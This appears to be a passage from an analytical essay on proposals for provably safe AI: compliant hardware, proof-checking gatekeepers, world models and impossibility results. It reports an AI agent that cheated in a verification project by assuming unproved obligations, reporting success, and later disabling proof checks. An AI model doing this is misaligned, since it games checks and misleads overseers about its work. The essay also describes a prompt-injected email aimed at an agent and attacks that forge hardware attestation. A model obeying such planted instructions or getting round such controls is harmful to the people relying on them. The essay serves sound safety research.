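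For GPUs, the plan requires a global industry standard that binds every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware, because people with dangerous programs would otherwise buy chips from makers that ignored it. Even with the standard, they could use chips already sold, which contain no proof checker and will run unproved code. *Provably safe systems* does not explain what to do about those chips. Governments could buy them back, supervise the buildings that contain them, or wait for them to wear out or become obsolete. Supervision and buy-backs would bring back the legal enforcement that the proposal is meant to replace, and waiting would leave the chips able to run unproved code for years.

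### How far proofs reach into hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro list the foundations of compliant hardware among their unsolved problems. Any physical device can be approximated as a computation, but a proof about the approximation establishes little about the device unless someone can bound the error. They want such bounds for everything from locks and motors to DNA synthesisers. They also want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, and a formal way to measure how far to trust its sensors. In one attack they cite, someone hides a capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which opens a back door when full. A proof about the chip's intended design would not reveal the capacitor.

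*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes the most complete recent attempt at a chain of proofs down to a chip. Over five weeks, Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed AI agents that produced application code, a verified compiler, a small verified operating layer and a design for a RISC-V processor. In August 2026 he submitted the processor design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures small designs together on shared chips.

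Lean checked the link from the specification to the circuit descriptions that the verified software generated. Later links used equivalence checks, in which a solver searches for any case where two versions of a circuit would behave differently. One check compared the generated descriptions with those given to the chip-design tools, and another compared the tools' input with the network of logic gates they produced. Hickey used a solver because no general tool yet exists for importing Verilog, the language of the descriptions, into Lean. The trusted base therefore includes the solver and the software that prepares its input.

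Proofs also covered only part of the circuit. The first submission had 902 flip-flops, each storing one bit, and 288 of them (32 per cent) came from artifacts that Lean had checked. These 288 belong to arithmetic units and the circuits that move data in and out of them. The other 614, including those of the processor core, came from descriptions that the AI agents wrote directly. The revised design has 1,468 flip-flops, and Hickey gives no equivalent percentage for it.

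The proofs do not cover semiconductor physics, which Hickey explicitly leaves to another discipline. No physical chip is available to test yet, and the estimated delivery date is May 2027. The work is good evidence that AI has made verified chip design much cheaper. It provides much less evidence about compliant hardware, which must refuse to run unproved programs and withstand attacks by its owner.

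### A proof for every action

Provable contracts don't require a new processor if software already controls the assets they protect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must supply a formal proof with each action it proposes. A program called the Airlock holds the assets, checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct.

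In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at all times: spending stays within €2,000 including fees, the passport goes only to the consulate, and every hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model and a prompt that both sides chose in advance. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

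The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for at most €900. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. When the agent claims its fee too early, the Airlock withholds payment until the agent proves that the bookings are complete and the visa has arrived. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

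The Airlock works out for itself what the agent must prove, much as the recipient does in Necula and Lee's method. Let *v* be what the agent can see, *C* the clauses, and *D*(*s*, *s′*) a model of the action, which holds if the action could take the system from state *s* to state *s′*. Leaving aside delays, the agent must prove:

for every active state *s* that fits *v* and satisfies *C*: some *s′* satisfies *D*(*s*, *s′*), and every such *s′* satisfies *C*

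In the model, the €900 booking raises spending by at most €900. If the agent has spent nothing so far, the total stays below €2,000 and the proof is easy. If it had already spent €1,200, the total could reach €2,100 and there would be no proof. At least one *s′* must exist because the model allows no outcome for a forbidden action, such as claiming the fee early. Without this requirement, "every outcome satisfies the clauses" would be trivially true for that action.

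The proof concerns only the action, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands. The Airlock does not detect the agent's greed or the malicious email, and does not need to. But the agent must keep producing proofs, because each one depends on the current state. A proof about a program covers all the states the program may encounter, so it needs to be checked only once.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean but left practical evaluation to future work. Nobody yet knows whether agents can find such proofs quickly and cheaply enough for ordinary business. The guarantee also assumes the models of the actions are accurate. If a hotel can add a charge that the model omits, spending can exceed the limit despite a valid proof.

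The family and the agency must also know that the Airlock is running the software they agreed on. They check this through attestation, in which a chip signs a report stating which software it is running. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check the software rather than who runs it. This holds only if the host cannot forge the report.

### Attacks on secure hardware

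*Provably safe systems* cites two products as examples of existing secure hardware. Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate part of a chip that generates and protects keys. Intel's SGX provides similar facilities, but the Xeon 7 will be the last Intel processor to include it, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). Intel is replacing SGX with TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. AMD has a similar system called SEV-SNP.

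Nvidia extends this protection to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using keys that trace back to the manufacturer. The GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after the whole chain of signatures passes verification. A compliant GPU would similarly withhold something until a check succeeds, but Nvidia's check only identifies the software and does not show that it meets any specification.

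Physical attacks have defeated even this weaker guarantee. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported an attack on Intel and AMD servers that used a device costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between processor and memory. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false attestation reports. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran unprotected GPU programs that appeared to be protected.

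In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another cheap device, which makes a processor read old data from memory as if it were new. The device can interfere with protected virtual machines from both Intel and AMD and forge attestation reports on TDX. Encrypting the memory does not stop it, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

Intel and AMD consider attacks like those Chuang and colleagues demonstrated out of scope, and say that customers must trust whoever runs the data centre. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but not for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which the person with physical access may be the one the chip is supposed to restrain. Manufacturers also cannot always fix the vulnerability, since Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

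Some attacks need no physical access. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which exploits electrical interference in the memory of Nvidia graphics cards. Repeatedly reading certain memory cells can change neighbouring ones that the program has no permission to touch. The attack combines this with a flaw in Nvidia's driver software to take over the computer. Such interference is a particular problem for proof-carrying code because, in Necula and Lee's model of a processor, reading a permitted address changes nothing else in memory. A program could therefore satisfy a proof based on that model and still corrupt data it never addressed.

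The attacks show that today's commercial parts are not compliant hardware, and that a convincing proof would have to cover memory chips, wiring and electrical interference as well as the processor's logic. Compliant hardware could still be possible, since none of the attacked products came with a proof of physical security.

### Unproved assumptions in cryptography

Even perfect hardware would need cryptography for its signatures, tokens and attestation reports. A digital signature is secure only if nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key, and mathematicians have never proved this for any practical scheme. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Cryptographers instead prove that a scheme is secure if some mathematical problem is hard, and treat years of failed attempts to solve that problem quickly as evidence that it is.

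Years of failed human attempts to break a signature scheme are weaker evidence that it is secure against an AI that is better at mathematics than people, since the AI might quickly find a method they missed. A compliant chip would therefore need a safe way to replace its signature scheme, and attackers could also target that update mechanism.

The same caution applies to systems that use cryptography in place of a full formal proof. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes translating a policy into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when an action complies. For instance, suppose a payment *p* must match an invoice *a*, and the payee *s* must be supplier 17 or supplier 23. The condition becomes:

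(*p* − *a*)² + (*s* − 17)²(*s* − 23)² = 0

Squares cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and the product is zero if either supplier matches. The agent then attaches a short cryptographic certificate showing that the equation holds, without necessarily revealing the payment details. But Gabbay notes that the certificate is valid only under certain cryptographic assumptions and up to a small probability of error.

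### Limits on AI chips in design and law

Current efforts to restrict AI chips are much more modest than checking proofs, and aim mostly to locate the chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed that export-controlled AI chips include a way to verify their location. Nvidia's attestation cannot do this, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which proposes identifying a GPU and its place in the network from timing measurements. Attestation can also mislead people about which machine they are using. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying an attestation report to a particular connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's report while diverting the data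 elsewhere. Chipmakers object more strongly to remote shutdown. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. His objection applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's tokens, because anyone who stole the issuer's keys or blocked its messages could control or shut down every chip that depended on them.

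## What changes when the program is an AGI

Necula and Lee wrote their packet filters by hand, and their safety policy covered little more than memory access. The most capable AI systems are neural networks that nobody fully understands. A safety policy for them would have to cover harm to people, and these systems may be better than any human at finding whatever a proof left out.

### Replacing the network with code

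A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the Python testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to be useful. Tegmark and Omohundro agree, so they want to run ordinary code instead.

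*Provably safe systems* argues that neural networks are powerful for learning algorithms rather than for running them. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so a training program can calculate which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Ordinary programs lack this property, and searching through them means dealing with an exponentially large number of possibilities. Once training has found a good algorithm, Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary parallel code to run it just as fast. It might even be faster, since older methods already beat networks at some basic tasks, such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions.

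This argument leaves out the hard step of finding a program with enough structure to verify. Anyone can write ordinary code that does the same arithmetic as a network with the same billions of numbers, but that code is no easier to verify than the network. A proof needs structure, such as separate modules and invariants. Physicists found a short formula for how objects fall, but nobody has found one for recognising a face, and one may not exist.

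Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to extract the structure. An AI could write down what it knows, as a scientist does, or another AI could examine its weights and work out the algorithm, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They concede that humans are the only species that can put their own skills into code fairly well. An AI may therefore have to reach AGI before it can do the same, which some researchers think would be too late.

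Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, was more hopeful. He pointed out that cats can't code at all, while people can code a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that the fraction of its knowledge a neural network can turn into code grows with its intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at turning what it knows into verified software. He gave no measurement of this fraction. Even if he is right, the amount of knowledge the network can't turn into code could still grow. If one network can code half of its 100 units of knowledge and its successor can code 60 per cent of 200, the part that nobody can verify rises from 50 units to 80.

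Tegmark reported that 2025 AI models, given a specification, could write a program and its proof 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. But because those tests start from a specification, they don't measure how much an AI can extract from its own weights.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some machine-learned systems would still have to be made safe. He also thinks that building AI only as a tool is an unstable approach, because anyone can turn a tool that recommends the best next action into an agent by adding a loop that carries out each recommendation.

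### Gatekeepers

Omohundro has since put more weight on letting the network run behind a gatekeeper, a verified component between an unverified AI and the actions it can take. The gatekeeper blocks any action that arrives without a valid proof, as the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues does. *Provably safe systems* had mentioned the idea only briefly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors, made it central.

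The approach is attractive because rules are often simpler than the skill of acting well within them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much less complex than a program that plays it well. A gatekeeper for chess would only have to check moves against the rules, even if nobody could understand how the player chose them.

A gatekeeper guarantees that every action passing through it meets the specification, provided that its model of the action is accurate. It guarantees nothing about the AI itself, which may have any goals and may use any channel the gatekeeper doesn't control, such as persuading the person who reads its output. A series of actions can also do harm even if each one complies, unless the specification accounts for earlier actions. Anyone who copies the weights can run the network without a gatekeeper, which is one reason the proposal still needs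 compliant hardware.

### From memory safety to harm

The recipient of a program can define every term in the rule "never write outside these sixteen bytes", because the rule is only about the states of a machine. But "never harm anyone" is about people, and whether it holds depends on biology, circumstances and what others do. The difference is clearest in machines that make DNA to order, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect against terrorists using AI to design a virus.

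Let *F* be a list of forbidden sequences. One possible specification is:

for every sequence *s* that the machine makes and every *f* in *F*: *f* does not occur in *s*

A short program can check this by comparing letters. The remaining proof, that the machine makes only what the program approves, is hard but concerns just one machine. To state that the machine never makes anything harmful, somebody would have to replace the comparison with a formula that is true of every harmful sequence and no others.

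| Rule for the machine | What the proof has to model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing on a forbidden list | the machine | misses dangers that nobody has listed |
| Make only what is on an approved list | the machine | blocks new sequences until somebody approves them |
| Make nothing harmful | the machine, human biology and what people might do with the product | nobody knows how to build the model |

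Omohundro has said that he and Tegmark had in mind an approved list, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and that the task was to stop a rogue AI from getting round it. That design is sensible and leaves the biological judgement to people. But the 2023 wording could be read more broadly, because it described design software that would refuse anything not "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues include both versions. They count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets. In another of their examples, an AI uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that, for any given sequence, the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound.

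Hatfield-Dodds thinks the broad version would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one deliberately simplified cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

The same problem arises in software, even when no biology is involved. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory, but to prove that its messages never trigger an undiscovered bug in another company's database, the programmer would need an exact model of that database, including the bug. Even with a perfect model, someone has to inspect the physical machine to establish that it matches the one in the proof.

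Omohundro replies that physicists already have accurate laws for everything in ordinary experience, that engineers have reliable simplified models, and that a proof about the future doesn't have to simulate it. One of his examples is a weight on a spring. If *m* is the mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *x* the distance from rest, *v* the speed and *a* the acceleration, then *ma* = −*kx*. The energy is

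*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

and it changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*), which is zero. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from rest, however long it swings. Bounds of this kind are useful for locks, motors and perhaps the casing of a chip. This one fails as soon as somebody pushes the weight, though, and nobody knows of a comparable quantity for an immune system or an economy.

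### A model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues set out what a guarantee about the world would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be a formal proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Necula and Lee's system had the same parts, but its world model covered only registers and memory.

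People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can allow a set of behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. A wider set makes the guarantee more reliable, but fewer actions pass verification because almost any action could end badly if somebody responds to it recklessly.

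Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection that the world is too complex partly by pointing out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps has at least a (1 − *ε*)ⁿ probability of being safe in reality. For *ε* = 0.001, that bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. They therefore also suggest limiting how long a system may run before the verifier has to approve it again, and switching to a simple backup when events contradict the model.

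They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's model might be as hard to read as the rest of the network. The defender's model also has to be right about every plan the gatekeeper might approve, while an attacker needs to be right about only one. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are written down, so a regulator can dispute them.

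Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't cause trouble. But moving a problem can be worthwhile if the new one is easier to check. Necula and Lee's method let people check a readable policy of four rules instead of an unknown program. An approved list of DNA sequences would be a similar improvement, but a model of everything that makes a molecule harmful would be harder to check than the decisions it was supposed to justify.

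### Correct proofs that miss the point

A specification can omit something essential even when engineers have a written standard to follow. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The proof tool, GNATprove, breaks a program's correctness into statements called obligations, and it proved all 49,280 of them. For a few components, such as the hash functions, the proofs covered what the code computes. For most of the collection, including every network protocol, they established only that the code would not fail while running, for example by reading outside an array.

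The clearest failure was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard derives each key by hashing four values in the order *K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier. The agent put *X* before *H*. Every proof obligation still passed, because nobody had stated the order as a property to prove. The opening exchange also seemed to work, since it depends only on *H*. The error appeared when the code was run with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted packet failed.

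In FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, the agent wrote a routine that always packed two bits into each number. That is correct only for the smallest version of the method, and published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In both cases, Philipp had something outside the proof to compare the code with. A specification of harm has no independent implementation to test against, so the first sign of an error in it might be the harm itself.

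Early in the project, an agent also cheated by inserting commands that made the tool assume obligations the agent could not prove, then reporting success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it, but the agent later switched off proof for many sections of code instead. Necula and Lee's recipient is better protected, because it works out for itself what the producer must prove and accepts no extra assumptions. But this protects only the proof, and wouldn't have helped with the SSH keys.

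### The strength of the adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that every AGI would probably be able to break into computers as well as the best human hackers. In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model from OpenAI, solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

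These results support the premise that AI is becoming much better at finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary systems. They are weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because they don't show how a formally verified network would have fared. The attack on the compression program lean-zip gives a small hint, since the agent found no faults in the proved code but found two just outside it.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

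The subtitle of *Provably safe systems* is "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for this claim starts from Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem, which is different from his more famous incompleteness theorems. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which those axioms are true. According to the theorem, a statement that is true in every model has a proof. So if a statement has no proof, it is false in at least one model.

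Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that, because a computer has a finite number of states, if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find such a violation, and a malicious one would use it, so humanity needs technology for which a safety proof exists.

For an exact description of a finite machine, the conclusion is correct and can be shown without Gödel, by checking every state the machine can reach. If none is unsafe, the complete list is a proof of safety, and if one is unsafe, the steps that lead to it are an attack. The finite number of states matters because a property of an infinite system can be true and still have no proof, since the axioms may also have unintended models in which it fails.

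But the list may be far too long for anyone to write. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Invariants can make a proof much shorter, as they did for seL4, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory some safe systems have no short proof at all. If nobody can find a proof, there may be an attack, or the system may be safe but its shortest proof too long to handle. The argument therefore doesn't show that every system without a known proof is open to attack, but it does give a reason to design systems so that they have short proofs.

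It also doesn't extend to physical behaviour that the axioms omit, such as the electrical interference that GPUBreach exploits.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone writing down the proof, but they reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fabricate. That is a good reason to prefer proofs wherever people can state the right property, but it doesn't provide a way to prove the absence of harm in general. A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues were more cautious. They recommended a portfolio of methods that includes testing and interpretability, and allowed that their approach might not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee.

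### Undecidability and the impossibility papers

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Proof-carrying code avoids this limit because the recipient only has to check the proof it receives, not decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects any program whose proof is missing or wrong, so it will reject some safe programs. Producers can make this less common by designing programs to be easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends.

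Two recent papers claim stronger limits, but their results depend heavily on how they define their terms. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

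In the simplest case, *A* is a system that always answers when asked whether a program always stops. Someone writes a program *G* that queries *A* about *G* itself. If *A* answers that *G* always stops, *G* runs forever. Otherwise, *G* stops at once. A safe *A* cannot answer that *G* always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So *G* does stop, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove this by the same reasoning, even though *A* can never give that answer.

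The proof is sound, but it hardly affects Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Under this definition, a single contrived program can disqualify a system as an AGI even if it outperforms people at everything useful. The proof also defines "safe" in terms of false statements, whereas the plan concerns what a program does. For a proof-checking chip, the result means that the chip will reject some programs that people can prove safe, a tradeoff the plan already included.

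*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can perform any computation and rewrite itself without restriction, and lets safety be any non-trivial property of what the system computes. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will remain safe after its next rewrite. A single fixed, finite system can still be checked in principle, though perhaps not in any feasible time. The paper also proves that a changing system can fool any verifier that judges systems by their behaviour on a limited set of inputs and accepts those that behave correctly on that set. This second result doesn't apply to proof checkers, because a formal proof can cover every input.

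Gumbau Mezquita identifies two drawbacks of proof-carrying code. The AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and it has to halt after each rewrite until the new version passes. He adds that no general guarantee covers the rechecking. A sound proof checker can reject whatever it cannot confirm, so this would be a serious problem only for a verifier that had to judge every program correctly. The two drawbacks still apply to an AI that improves itself, which has to keep running its old version if it designs a better successor but cannot prove it safe.
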